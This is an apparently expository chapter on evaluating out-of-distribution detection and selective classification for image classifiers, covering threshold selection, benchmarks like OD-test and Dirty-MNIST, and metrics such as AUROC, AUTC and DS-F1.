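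Training with outliers may help a classifier separate MNIST digits from EMNIST letters, even if the outliers look nothing like letters. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained a digit classifier on equal numbers of digits and general photographs from a collection of 50 million. The network had to give low confidence to the photographs and to every image within a small distance of them. They enforced this by calculating an upper limit on the confidence. They report state-of-the-art separation of the digits from the letters, although the network saw no letters in training.

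## Experiments that change where the threshold comes from

AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold, but the designer of a working classifier has to set one before knowing which unseen datasets its inputs will come from. Researchers have used four kinds of information to set the threshold, and the choice can triple how often the same detector misses OOD images.

### Four sources for a threshold

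The simplest way to set the threshold is to take a quantile of the scores of held-out ID images, as in conformal calibration. The designer can also collect a validation set of OOD images, such as printed letters, and pick the threshold that best separates them from held-out digits.

An evaluator can also choose the threshold on the test OOD set itself, after seeing the scores of the same images used to compute the final results. The last source is a refusal budget, a limit on the share of all inputs that the classifier may refuse. Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, give the example of a bank that sends refused loan applications to its staff, who can handle only a limited number.

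| Source | What it requires | Available in deployment? | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile of ID scores | Held-out ID images | Yes | False refusal rate |
| Validation OOD set | Held-out ID images and some foreign images | Yes, but later foreign images may differ | Balance of errors on that OOD set |
| Test OOD set | The foreign images used in the final test | No | Balance of errors on the test set |
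| Refusal budget | A limit, and unlabelled inputs or a record of past refusals | Yes | Share of all inputs refused |

The four thresholds in the earlier example of MNIST against KMNIST apply to the same scores, but each could have come from a different source. Allowing 5% false refusals gives B, with a missed-OOD rate of 20%. Using the KMNIST scores to maximise balanced accuracy gives C, with a rate of 10%. Tuning on a harder OOD set, such as handwritten letters, might give D, with a rate of 5%. If 1% of inputs are KMNIST images and the budget allows 1.5% refusals, the threshold is roughly A, with a rate of 50%.

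### OD-test: tune on one foreign dataset, test on another

A detector tuned and tested on the same OOD dataset may have learned only to recognise that dataset. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a procedure with three datasets, called OD-test, to expose this:

1. Train the method on a source dataset, such as MNIST. This leaves a family of possible refusal rules, for example one for each threshold on the softmax probability.
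2. From that family, choose the rule that best separates held-out source images from a validation OOD set, such as FashionMNIST.
3. Measure the rule's accuracy on the source test images and a third dataset, such as notMNIST.
4. Repeat for all compatible combinations of datasets and average the results.

The accuracy is balanced, so guessing scores 50%. Shafaei and colleagues used six datasets as sources: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two sets of larger photographs, TinyImageNet and STL-10. They used NotMNIST and two kinds of random noise only as foreign data. They tested each method on 46 pairs in the usual way and on 308 triplets with OD-test.

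A network trained directly to distinguish source images from images in the validation OOD set was almost perfect on new images from those two datasets, but averaged only 68% when the foreign images came from a third. A network that has seen only digits and clothing can succeed by learning, for instance, that filled-in shapes are foreign, which does not help it recognize letters as foreign.

In general, methods with more freedom to adapt to the validation set had the most inflated results in two-dataset tests. A rule that thresholds one score can adapt very little, since the validation set determines only the threshold, whereas adding a "none of these" class lets the whole network learn from the outlier images.

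OD-test also found a gap in accuracy between small and large images. On MNIST, Shafaei and colleagues got nearly perfect accuracy from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, by refusing images with unusual reconstruction errors. Distance to the nearest training images, measured on raw pixels, did at least as well as the other methods on small images but fell towards chance on the larger photographs. ODIN did best on the larger photographs, but its average accuracy was still below 80%.

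Image size is only part of the explanation. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size and number of images, but every method except the nearest-neighbour one was substantially less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes and more varied images. A test on MNIST alone would have missed both effects.

### ODIN and SNGP at three thresholds

Four years later, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP, using thresholds from three sources. ODIN uses an adjustable softmax temperature and makes a small change to each input image. SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process) uses features that roughly preserve distances between images, and an output layer that accounts for distance from the training data. The unseen datasets were TinyImageNet, SVHN and LSUN, a collection of scene photographs.

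The first threshold was set so that the classifier refused 5% of CIFAR-10 images. The second was set where the false refusal rate equalled the missed-OOD rate on CIFAR-100, which served as a validation OOD set. The third was set by the same rule, but separately for each test dataset.

| Detector and unseen dataset | AUROC | Missed, ID threshold | Missed, CIFAR-100 threshold | Missed, own threshold |
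|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, TinyImageNet | 99.11% | 4.30% | 0.46% | 4.71% |
| ODIN, LSUN | 97.89% | 11.40% | 1.88% | 4.40% |
| ODIN, SVHN | 89.90% | 50.92% | 17.00% | 18.51% |
| SNGP, TinyImageNet | 97.38% | 14.11% | 3.19% | 8.36% |
| SNGP, LSUN | 99.09% | 5.02% | 0.89% | 5.01% |
| SNGP, SVHN | 99.06% | 4.95% | 0.77% | 4.97% |
| False refusal rate | – | 5% | ODIN 19.56%, SNGP 16.22% | Same as missed rate |

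One of ODIN's figures for LSUN must be a misprint. If some threshold refuses 4.40% of familiar images and misses 4.40% of LSUN images, a stricter threshold that refuses 5% of familiar images cannot miss 11.40% of LSUN images.

With the ID threshold, ODIN misses about half of the house numbers. With the CIFAR-100 threshold, it misses only 17.00%, but false refusals of familiar images rise from 5% to 19.56%. If a paper reported only one of these operating points, a reader's impression of the detector would depend heavily on which one it was.

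The CIFAR-100 threshold is strict because CIFAR-100 photographs look much like CIFAR-10 photographs, so the two error rates become equal only when both are high. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose CIFAR-100 for its closeness to the training data. An easier validation set would have given a looser threshold. If they had used TinyImageNet to set ODIN's threshold, ODIN would have refused 4.71% of familiar images (last column). That is slightly looser than the 5% threshold, so ODIN would have missed at least 50.92% of house numbers. The choice of validation set alone can therefore move the share of house numbers missed from 17% to more than half.

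### Why separate thresholds flatter a detector

The last column makes ODIN look better than it could be in use. It suggests that ODIN can keep both error rates at 4.71% against TinyImageNet and at 18.51% against SVHN, but these results need two different thresholds. A classifier cannot switch between them because incoming images are not labeled with the foreign dataset they come from.

Suppose the foreign images are split evenly between these two datasets. Using a separate threshold for each dataset gives the lowest average error, with a false refusal rate and a missed-OOD rate of 11.6% each, but nobody could deploy that arrangement. At the single ID threshold, the false refusal rate is 5% and the missed-OOD rate is 27.6%, which average 16.3%. At the single CIFAR-100 threshold, the rates are 19.6% and 8.7%, which average 14.1%.

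The OOD-positive version of FPR95 has the same problem. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend setting one threshold on ID data or on a separate validation OOD set, then keeping it for every test dataset.

### The area under the threshold curve

In the same paper, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that AUROC hides how difficult it is to choose a threshold. To illustrate this, they simulated the scores of nine detectors in three groups. AUROCs were almost equal within each group, at 100%, just over 95% and nearly 85%.

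In the first group, detector 1 leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores, while detector 2 separates them perfectly but with almost no gap. A small change in the threshold therefore does a lot of harm to detector 2 but none to detector 1. In the second group, detector 4's ID and OOD scores are close together, so setting the threshold slightly too low refuses many ID images, and setting it slightly too high misses many OOD images. In the third group, detector 7's ID scores are spread evenly over the whole range, yet it has the group's best AUPR when OOD inputs are treated as the positive class.

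Their proposed supplement, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1. It averages the areas under the two error curves as the threshold t moves across that range:

AUTC = ½ (∫₀¹ F(t) dt + ∫₀¹ M(t) dt)

Here F is the false refusal rate and M is the missed-OOD rate. A detector that scores every ID image 0 and every OOD image 1 has an AUTC of 0, the best possible value, while an uninformative detector has an AUTC of 0.5. Of the nine detectors, detectors 1 and 6 did best, and detector 4 did worst despite its high AUROC.

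The formula has a simpler form. The area under F is the average ID score, and the area under M is one minus the average OOD score, so:

AUTC = ½ (1 + average ID score − average OOD score)

For ODIN against SVHN, the two average scores are about 0.45 and 0.65, which gives an AUTC of 0.40. For SNGP, they are 0.03 and 0.66, which gives an AUTC of 0.18. AUTC therefore measures only the distance between the two averages, which depends on the scale of the scores.

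Suppose every digit scores 0.4 and every KMNIST image scores 0.6, so AUTC is 0.4. Replacing each score s with 1 / (1 + exp(−30(s − 0.5))) moves the digits to 0.05 and the KMNIST images to 0.95, and AUTC falls to 0.05. The images stay in the same order, so the new scores allow exactly the same refusals. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can change AUTC in this way, and they also warn that it weights both kinds of error equally and penalises scores that are accurate probabilities.

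Rescaling matters less than it seems to in the simulated detectors, because a threshold set from data moves with the scores. If a designer sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of digit scores, rescaling the scores also rescales the threshold, and the classifier refuses the same images. A narrow gap is a problem when someone fixes the threshold's numerical value in advance, as Feng and colleagues did with 0.3 nats, or when a device stores scores too coarsely to resolve the gap.

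The experiment with real detectors also counts against using AUTC to rank them. On TinyImageNet, SNGP has the better AUTC, 0.26 compared with 0.34 for ODIN. But when each refuses 5% of familiar images, SNGP fails to refuse 14.11% of TinyImageNet images and ODIN only 4.30%. ODIN also has the better AUROC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues note that each detector's performance changed most between the two shared thresholds on the dataset where its AUTC was highest, but its AUROC was also lowest there. They leave open whether wider separation leads to more robust detection.

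### ID quantiles tested on random pixels

More recent studies have followed the advice on thresholds unevenly. The 2024 benchmark by Pugnana and colleagues compares 18 methods of selective classification, in which a classifier refuses inputs it would probably get wrong, on 44 datasets, 20 of them image datasets. It sets each threshold from a quantile of confidence scores on held-out ID data, with target coverage on ID data ranging from 70% to 99%.

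This worked well on ordinary test data. For datasets with more than two classes, four methods never fell more than two percentage points short of the target. Pugnana and colleagues then gave the image classifiers images made of random pixels. An ideal classifier would refuse all of them, so its coverage on this OOD set (its missed-OOD rate) would be zero.

No method achieved this on all 20 image datasets. The best used the entropy of an ensemble's predictions. On average, it accepted 46% of the random images when its target coverage on familiar images was 99%, and 15% when the target was 70%. The second-best used the same kind of ensemble but averaged the networks' largest softmax probabilities. It accepted 70% of the random images at the 99% target and 22% at the 70% target.

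The results also depended on the training data. After training on SVHN, most methods refused nearly all the noise, at least for the five lowest coverage targets. After training on TissueMNIST, a set of small microscope images of kidney cells, most accepted almost all of it at every target. The two exceptions, ensemble entropy and REG (which trains a second network to predict the classifier's loss), refused all of it.

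REG was among the worst methods at avoiding errors on ordinary images, but the averaged softmax probability of an ensemble was the best. A method chosen for refusing likely mistakes may therefore be poor at refusing foreign inputs. However, as with Feng and colleagues' networks, results on noise are weak evidence of how a method handles images of shoes or letters.

### A threshold that follows a refusal budget

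Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025), in *SNAP-UQ*, describe a detector for microcontrollers, which are chips with very little memory. It predicts the activity of a few layers, each from the layer before, and treats a large prediction error as a warning. For most tests of its alarms, they chose one threshold on a development stream and kept it fixed on separate test streams. However, they name only one OOD dataset for each task, such as FashionMNIST for MNIST, so the OOD images in the two streams, though different, probably came from the same dataset. This is a weaker test than OD-test.

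They also offer two ways to keep refusals within a budget b. One is to choose the threshold on development data so that the classifier refuses no more than a share b of them. (The paper asks for the largest such threshold, but must mean the smallest, because the largest would refuse nothing.) The other adjusts the threshold τ after every input:

τₜ₊₁ = τₜ + κ(Aₜ − b)

Aₜ is 1 if the classifier refused input t and 0 if it accepted it, and κ is a small step size. With a budget of 5% and κ = 0.01, each refusal raises the threshold by 0.0095 and each acceptance lowers it by 0.0005. These changes cancel out when the classifier refuses 5% of inputs.

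This controller needs no labels, and it will meet its budget on almost any stream of inputs. Adding up the changes over T inputs gives:

average refusal rate − b = (τ_T₊₁ − τ₁) / (κT)

Scores lie between 0 and 1, and the threshold overshoots that range by at most one step. So with κ = 0.01, the average refusal rate over 10,000 inputs is within about one percentage point of the budget. Lamaakal and colleagues also clip the threshold to this range, which can make the equation slightly inexact. Their description of the controller includes no measurements of its performance.

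A budget limits all refusals together, whether they are right or wrong. If a share π of inputs is foreign, the classifier can refuse at most a share b / π of the foreign ones, so:

missed-OOD rate ≥ 1 − b / π

In the earlier example, threshold A refused about 1.5% of inputs when 1% of them were KMNIST images, and missed half of those images. If the share of KMNIST images rose to half, threshold A would refuse 25.5% of inputs. A controller with a budget of 1.5% would respond by raising the threshold until at least 97% of the KMNIST images got through, making the classifier more permissive when foreign images became common.

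When no foreign images arrive, the controller instead lowers the threshold until the classifier refuses 1.5% of ordinary digits. A fixed ID quantile keeps the false refusal rate steady as long as the digits don't change, and lets total refusals grow when foreign images arrive. This is safer for people who rely on the labels but could overwhelm those who review the refusals.

### A chosen threshold that refused everything

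Looking at the test data does not guarantee a useful threshold either. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images and documents. It made some questions unanswerable, for example by hiding part of a picture or removing a page. These questions differ from images from an unseen dataset, but the models follow the same refusal rule and decline to answer when their confidence is below a threshold.

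One baseline used the probabilities of Qwen 2.5-32B-VL, an open-weight model. Madhusudhan and colleagues found the best thresholds on the test questions to be 0.98 for one set and 0.99 for the other. At both thresholds the model refused every question, so it scored 100% on unanswerable questions and 0% on answerable ones, the degenerate case described in the calculations above.

The criterion for choosing the threshold may be partly responsible. It was a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient that also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as errors. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and refusing everything was recorded as 0. The picture-based set has 300 answerable and 253 unanswerable questions, and Qwen answered about half of the answerable ones correctly. Suppose a threshold refuses 40 unanswerable questions and 20 answerable ones, and the model gets half of the other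 280 answerable questions right. The threshold refuses 16% of the unanswerable questions and only 7% of the answerable ones, but the coefficient is negative. Refusing everything would then score higher, even though the confidence scores contain some useful information.

In another baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, rated its confidence from 1 to 5. On the picture-based set, refusing only at a confidence of 1 worked best and caught 5.5% of unanswerable questions. The best threshold for the long-document set was 4 or below, which caught 76.6%. Madhusudhan and colleagues label these results an upper bound because they chose the thresholds on the test questions. For their main comparisons they used a single threshold of 3, which caught 26.6% on the picture-based set and 52.8% on the long-document set.

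### The case for reporting only AUROC

OOD researchers followed Hendrycks and Gimpel in adopting AUROC and AUPR as their main metrics, neither of which requires choosing a threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found no paper in the field that omitted AUROC, though most also reported an error rate at some threshold.

Researchers who report only AUROC can reply that the user should choose the threshold, since the user knows how harmful each mistake is. The ODIN results give this reply some support, because ODIN misses 17% or 51% of house numbers depending on the source of the threshold, while its AUROC is 89.90% either way.

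AUROC also ranked the two detectors correctly in that experiment. On each of the three unseen datasets, the one with the higher AUROC missed fewer images at a 5% false refusal rate. AUROC might have helped with the Qwen baseline too, by showing whether the confidence scores were uninformative or the criterion had produced a bad threshold.

The main lesson of OD-test is to keep the final foreign dataset out of tuning. A researcher could do that and still report AUROC on that dataset, so OD-test is not really evidence against AUROC. But tuning on the test OOD set is possible even without a threshold, as when the study of spiking networks chose the best temperature for each test pair.

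The reply is weaker when a reader wants to know what the classifier will do. Few people would guess from ODIN's AUROC of 89.90% that it fails to refuse half of the house-number images at a 5% false refusal rate. They also can't calculate this from the AUROC, because detectors with the same AUROC can have different error rates.

A researcher who has computed an AUROC already has the ID and OOD scores. They can set one threshold on held-out ID images and report the missed-OOD rate for every unseen dataset, without collecting more data or knowing how harmful each type of error is. A reader who weighs these errors differently may want another threshold, and can find its error rates from the ROC curve if the paper includes it.

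## Experiments that change which images are counted

After fixing the network, score and threshold, the evaluator still has to decide which images to count. The missed-OOD rate for "MNIST against EMNIST" can change by tens of percentage points depending on the version of EMNIST. The false refusal rate can change as much depending on whether the ID images include ambiguous digits.

### Which EMNIST, and which letters

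EMNIST comes in six versions, and only Letters has no digits. Suppose a digit classifier accepts 95% of digits and 10% of letters. The last column shows its missed-OOD rate on each version if an evaluator counts every image in that version as out-of-distribution.

| EMNIST version | Classes | Images | Share that are digits | Missed-OOD rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By_Class | 62 | 814,255 | 49% | 52% |
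| By_Merge | 47 | 814,255 | 49% | 52% |
| Balanced | 47 | 131,600 | 21% | 28% |
| Letters | 26 | 145,600 | 0% | 10% |
| Digits | 10 | 280,000 | 100% | 95% |
| MNIST | 10 | 70,000 | 100% | 95% |

The 52% comes mostly from digits that the classifier was right to accept. The calculation assumes that the classifier treats EMNIST's digits like MNIST's, although their different framing might cause more refusals. *SOAK* (2024), a study of whether patterns learned from one dataset carry over to another, uses 70,000 EMNIST digits and expects a model trained on MNIST to classify them reasonably well. So "EMNIST" can refer to images that a digit classifier should label or to images it should refuse.

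The total for Letters is 145,600 images. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (2026) gives the official split as 124,800 training and 20,800 test images in 26 balanced classes, which matches the larger of the two published totals. The smaller total, 103,600 images in 37 classes, is 2,800 images per class, the same as in Balanced, so the row containing it in the table by Cohen and colleagues may describe the letters in Balanced.

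*SOAK* notes that raw EMNIST images appear rotated by 90 degrees relative to MNIST. An evaluator who forgets to correct this runs a different test, probably an easier one for some letters. For example, an upright I looks like a 1, but on its side it is a dash that resembles no digit.

Even upright letters from the right version include some that look like digits. When Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on letters and digits together, the digit 1 and the lower-case letters l and i were among the most common confusions. Studies of digit classifiers usually give one figure for all 26 letters, as the study of spiking networks did, so the effect of such letters is easiest to show with invented rates. Suppose the classifier accepts 80% of the images of three letters, O, I and L, and 10% of the images of the other 23. If all letters are equally common, the missed-OOD rate is:

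(3 × 80% + 23 × 10%) / 26 = 18.1%

Dropping the letters O, I and L reduces the missed-OOD rate to 10%. These three letters make up less than an eighth of the images but about half of the misses. In the By_Class and By_Merge versions of the dataset, letters appear about as often as they do in English text, where O, I and L together make up roughly 18.5% of letters. Testing the same classifier on letters from either version would give a missed-OOD rate of about 23%.

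The case for removing look-alikes is that a handwritten O, cut out of its word, may be identical to a zero. No detector can separate identical images, so counting them as misses lowers every detector's score without showing which detector is better. Even the optimal rule would accept many of them. If round shapes are as common among the letters as among the digits, and only 1% of inputs are letters, a round shape is almost certainly a zero.

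The argument for keeping ambiguous letters such as O in the test set is that a system reading postcodes or number plates will meet real Os, and reading one as a zero has the same consequences whether or not the mistake was avoidable. Removing these letters also lets the evaluator improve the result. An evaluator who checks which letters the classifier accepts, and then calls those letters ambiguous, is using the detector's mistakes to choose the test images.

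Dropping whole letters is also imprecise, because the L class contains both the lower-case l, which looks like a 1, and the capital L, which doesn't. It would be fairer to have people who haven't seen the scores mark the images that could pass for digits, and then report the rate with and without those images.

Benchmarks for photographs also remove images, but usually for a different reason. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 against near-OOD datasets with 2,502 overlapping images removed and far-OOD datasets with 1,305 removed. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) leaves out several whole datasets because they contain ID examples. Photographs of known classes are wrongly labelled as OOD, so removing them corrects the test. The same reason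 doesn't justify removing a letter O, because Xia and Bouganis define OOD inputs by their classes and not by their appearance, and an O still belongs to a letter class.

### How many images, and how many of each class

A rate p measured on n independently drawn images has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / n). For a missed-OOD rate of 10%, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points with 250 images and 0.3 points with 10,000, so the 95% confidence intervals are about 6% to 14% and 9.4% to 10.6%. A sample of 250 images is too small to distinguish a detector that misses 10% of OOD images from one that misses 12%, but Raina's samples of 5,000 are probably large enough.

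In the example with three look-alike letters, some of the sampling error comes from chance differences in how often each letter appears. A random sample of 260 letters contains 30 look-alikes on average, but a count anywhere from 20 to 40 would not be unusual. Taking exactly ten images of each letter removes this variation and reduces the standard error of the 18.1% rate from 2.4 to 1.9 percentage points.

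Ten images are too few to measure a single letter's acceptance rate, since a 10% rate would have a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. The full Letters test set has 800 images per letter, which reduces the error to about one point. An evaluator who has already scored the whole set could therefore publish acceptance rates by letter with almost no extra work.

Taking the first images in a file is riskier than sampling at random. If the file is sorted by letter, the first 10,000 of the 20,800 test images end halfway through M, so they include I and L but not O, S or Z.

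The formula also assumes that the images are independent. The NIST collection contains the handwriting of more than 500 people, and a classifier that accepts one person's O will probably accept that person's other Os. This makes the true sampling error larger than the formula gives. Keeping or dropping three letters changes the rate by eight points, while the standard error with 10,000 images is about 0.4 points or less, so a large sample doesn't settle which letters to include.

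### Ambiguous digits among the ID images

The choice of in-distribution (ID) images can make a detector look much better or worse. Valdenegro-Toro points out that some ID images always have high uncertainty because they are difficult or mislabelled. MNIST contains few of these, so a test on MNIST shows little about how well a score separates out-of-distribution images from ambiguous ID ones.

Dirty-MNIST adds many ambiguous digits to MNIST. Its makers generated them with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. They mixed the lists of two digits, such as a 4 and a 9, and decoded the result into a picture that resembles both. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that they labeled each picture by drawing at random from the probabilities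 an existing MNIST model gave it. They then filtered the pictures by mutual information and selected them to cover a range of entropies.

The Dirty-MNIST training set has 60,000 MNIST digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones (*Courtroom Analogy*, 2026). The test set has 10,000 MNIST digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones (Yoon and Kim, *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, 2025), so six of every seven in-distribution test images are ambiguous. If an entropy threshold refuses 2% of MNIST digits and 50% of ambiguous ones, its false refusal rate is 2% on MNIST and 43% on Dirty-MNIST.

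The 60,000 ambiguous test images probably include repeats. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty* found 1,392 duplicates in Ambiguous-MNIST and kept 10,608 unique images. These add up to 12,000, a tenth of the 120,000 ambiguous images in the training and test sets, which is consistent with each picture appearing ten times with separately drawn labels. If so, the sampling error of a refusal rate depends on about 6,000 different test pictures, not 60,000.

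Papers also differ in what they call Dirty-MNIST. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) includes FashionMNIST as a third part, while Yoon and Kim use the name only for the clean and ambiguous digits. In both versions, the networks train on both kinds of digits, and the out-of-distribution images come from FashionMNIST.

The benchmark was designed to test whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty identify different kinds of image. Ambiguous digits should have high aleatoric uncertainty, and clothing should have high epistemic uncertainty. Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, trained a small Bayesian network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The aleatoric score separated ambiguous digits from clean ones with an AUROC of 97.0%. Their test of epistemic uncertainty, separating clothing from all the digits, gave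 a lower AUROC of 84.7%.

They also compared two activation functions, the formulas a network applies to each unit's output. With ReLU, which is very common, and with the network's weights stored at reduced precision, the scores still separated clean digits from everything else, but clothing and ambiguous digits overlapped heavily. With SoftPlus, a smoother function, all three groups formed distinct clusters. A test of clean MNIST against FashionMNIST might not have revealed this fault in the ReLU network, because it appears only when ambiguous digits count as ID.

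*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also needed two scores to tell the three groups apart. Predictive entropy separated clean digits from ambiguous ones. Adding feature density, which measures how common an image's features are in the training data, distinguished clothing as well.

Yoon and Kim's results fit this division of labour less well. They tested evidential deep learning (EDL), in which a single network predicts a distribution over class probabilities, and F-EDL, their more flexible version. They report AUPR with the digits as the positive class. If they counted all 70,000 digits and 10,000 clothing images, random ordering would score 87.5%, so the last column rescales each result to make random ordering 0% and perfect ordering 100%.

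| Method | AUPR against FashionMNIST | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| F-EDL | 99.76% | 98% |
| DDU (feature density) | 98.49% | 88% |
| Largest softmax probability | 98.10% | 85% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 94.68% | 57% |
| EDL | 92.23% | 38% |

The softmax score did better than dropout and ordinary EDL, even though it should confuse ambiguous digits with clothing. EDL's epistemic scores for the two groups overlapped substantially, so a score called "epistemic" may not measure epistemic uncertainty in practice.

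The studies also disagree about how a good epistemic score should behave. Yoon and Kim want it to rise from clean digits to ambiguous digits to clothing. Borras and colleagues want it close to zero for ambiguous digits, which fits the definition better, since a network trained on 60,000 such images has little to learn from more of them. However, the way the dataset was built may favour this result. Its makers filtered the ambiguous digits by mutual information, presumably keeping those with low values, so a similar score is likely to be low on them too.

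### ID images that the classifier gets wrong

On Dirty-MNIST the classifiers mislabelled about one test image in six, partly because the labels are random draws. An evaluator has to decide whether refusing such an image is a mistake, and there are three common answers:

- Count every refused ID image as a mistake, which makes accepting a misclassified one correct. This is the usual OOD test.
- Exclude misclassified images and measure false refusals only on images that the classifier gets right.
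- Count accepting a misclassified image as an error, like accepting a foreign one.

The choice hardly matters for MNIST, where a good classifier misclassifies very few digits. Cohen and colleagues note that at accuracies above 99.7% the labels become questionable. The choice matters a lot for harder datasets. Suppose a classifier labels 7,700 of 10,000 ID images correctly. Three hypothetical detectors, X, Y and Z, each accept 2,000 of 10,000 foreign images but differ in which ID images they refuse.

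| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified images refused | 500 | 1,540 | 500 |
| Misclassified images refused | 1,500 | 460 | 0 |
| False refusal rate, all ID images | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| False refusal rate, misclassified images excluded | 6.5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Wrong labels among all accepted images | 28.0% | 38.4% | 37.4% |

The usual test ranks Z first and doesn't distinguish X from Y. Excluding misclassified images doesn't distinguish X from Z, although Z lets through all 2,300 errors. Only the last row ranks X first, and it is the row that matters to someone who wants as few wrong labels as possible. A researcher who wants to know whether a detector recognises foreign images may still prefer the usual test, because the last row also measures how well the detector catches ordinary errors.

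Xia and Bouganis showed in 2022 that the choice of which images to count can change which score looks better. They trained a ResNet-50, a large convolutional network, on 200 classes of photographs, and it misclassified 19% of its test images. They then measured how well each score separated correctly classified images from the two groups a user would want to refuse, which are misclassified images and images from unseen datasets.

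| AUROC for separating correctly classified images from | Softmax score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified ID images | 90.41% | 82.05% |
| Foreign images, average over nine datasets | 91.00% | 92.06% |

The energy score was slightly better than the softmax score at detecting foreign images on average, but much worse at detecting misclassified ones. On iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, energy beat softmax in the usual OOD test but was no better at separating foreign images from correctly classified ones. Its advantage came from giving misclassified images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones, which improves the result in the usual test because both count as images the classifier should accept.

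Their remedy, SIRC, keeps the softmax score and makes it stricter when a second score looks abnormal. One choice for the second score is the total size of the image's features. Let s be one minus the largest softmax probability, v the second score, and m and σ the mean and standard deviation of v on ID images. With their recommended settings, SIRC's uncertainty score is:

s × (1 + exp(−(v − m + 3σ) / σ))

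For an image with an average v, the exponential is 0.05, so SIRC ranks ordinary images almost as softmax does. It lost less than 0.2 points of AUROC on misclassified images. If v is five standard deviations below average, the exponential is 7.4, and a softmax uncertainty of 0.05 becomes 0.42. With a second score that measures how far an image's features lie outside their usual range of directions, the average AUROC on foreign images rose from 91.00% to 92.56%.

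Yoon and Kim's Dirty-MNIST results show a similar contrast. DDU, the feature-density method, was among the best at detecting clothing, but its AUPR for identifying the digits it had labelled correctly was 82.73%. Since 84.05% of its labels were correct, ranking the digits at random would have scored about the same.

### Two thresholds and a joint score

Li and colleagues evaluate both tasks together and give each its own score and threshold. The classifier labels an image only if one score suggests that it is ID and the other that its label is right. An accepted image counts as a success if it is ID and has the right label. Precision is the share of accepted images that are successes, and recall is the number of successes divided by the number of ID images. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, simplifies to:

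F1 = 2 × successes / (accepted images + ID images)

Detectors X, Y and Z would have F1 scores of 72.0%, 61.6% and 67.0%. DS-F1 ("double scoring" F1) is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves on the test images. It also increases with classification accuracy, so a classifier with 77.3% accuracy can't score above 87.2%, even if it refuses every foreign image and every image it would mislabel.

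The second metric, DS-AURC, is the average share of wrong labels among accepted images across all levels of coverage, with coverage counted over ID images only. The share at each level is computed with the pair of thresholds that makes it smallest. Lower values are better, and Li and colleagues multiply them by 1,000.

To show why joint evaluation matters, they trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one with standard training and one with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another and mixes their labels. With MNIST as the foreign dataset, the CutMix network had the better AUROC using KLM, a score that compares an image's softmax probabilities with the typical probabilities for each class. It also had slightly higher classification accuracy, but it was worse at giving low confidence to its own errors. The standard network did better on both joint metrics.

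The reversal is not general. Li and colleagues also tested the two networks on far-OOD datasets, including MNIST, house numbers, textures and scenes. Which network did better there depended on the OOD score used alongside the softmax score. In the table, KNN is the distance to nearby training images, and OpenMax adjusts the class outputs to leave some probability for an unknown class.

| OOD score | DS-F1, standard | DS-F1, CutMix | DS-AURC, standard | DS-AURC, CutMix |
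|---|---|---|---|---|
| KLM | 57.09 | 55.88 | 351.05 | 390.84 |
| KNN | 58.26 | 59.83 | 334.68 | 312.48 |
| OpenMax | 57.09 | 60.75 | 365.87 | 350.24 |

CutMix did better than the standard network on both metrics with KNN and OpenMax. On near-OOD datasets, the standard network did better with every score tested. The original comparison therefore shows that AUROC and a joint metric can disagree, but not that standard training is generally more reliable than CutMix.

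Two thresholds can never do worse than one on DS-F1, because the search over pairs includes pairs in which one threshold refuses nothing. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than whether there is one. On near-OOD datasets the gain was tiny, from 67.42 with the softmax score alone to 67.67 with the best combination. On far-OOD datasets it was about two points, from 57.03 to 59.16. Separate thresholds are a practical substitute for the optimal rule, which needs only one threshold.

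Both metrics also use thresholds chosen on the test images, which Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warned against. To measure how much this matters, Li and colleagues chose thresholds with CIFAR-10 as the foreign dataset and then tested on MNIST. Two thresholds gave an F1 of 26.0, still above the 24.9 from the better single threshold. Choosing the two thresholds on the test images would have raised F1 to 31.9, a gain about five times as large as the gain from adding the second threshold.

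### Half digits and half letters

Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, trained networks on MNIST and tested them on its 10,000 test digits mixed with 10,000 images from EMNIST Letters. The classifier accepts the images it is most certain about, and every accepted letter counts as an error. The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate against coverage, which here is the share of all 20,000 images accepted. A smaller area under the curve is better.

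The mixture limits the accuracy a classifier can reach, as it did for DUQ's rejection curve. Even a perfect classifier is only 50% accurate at full coverage. It accepts all the digits first, so its errors begin only when coverage exceeds 50%.

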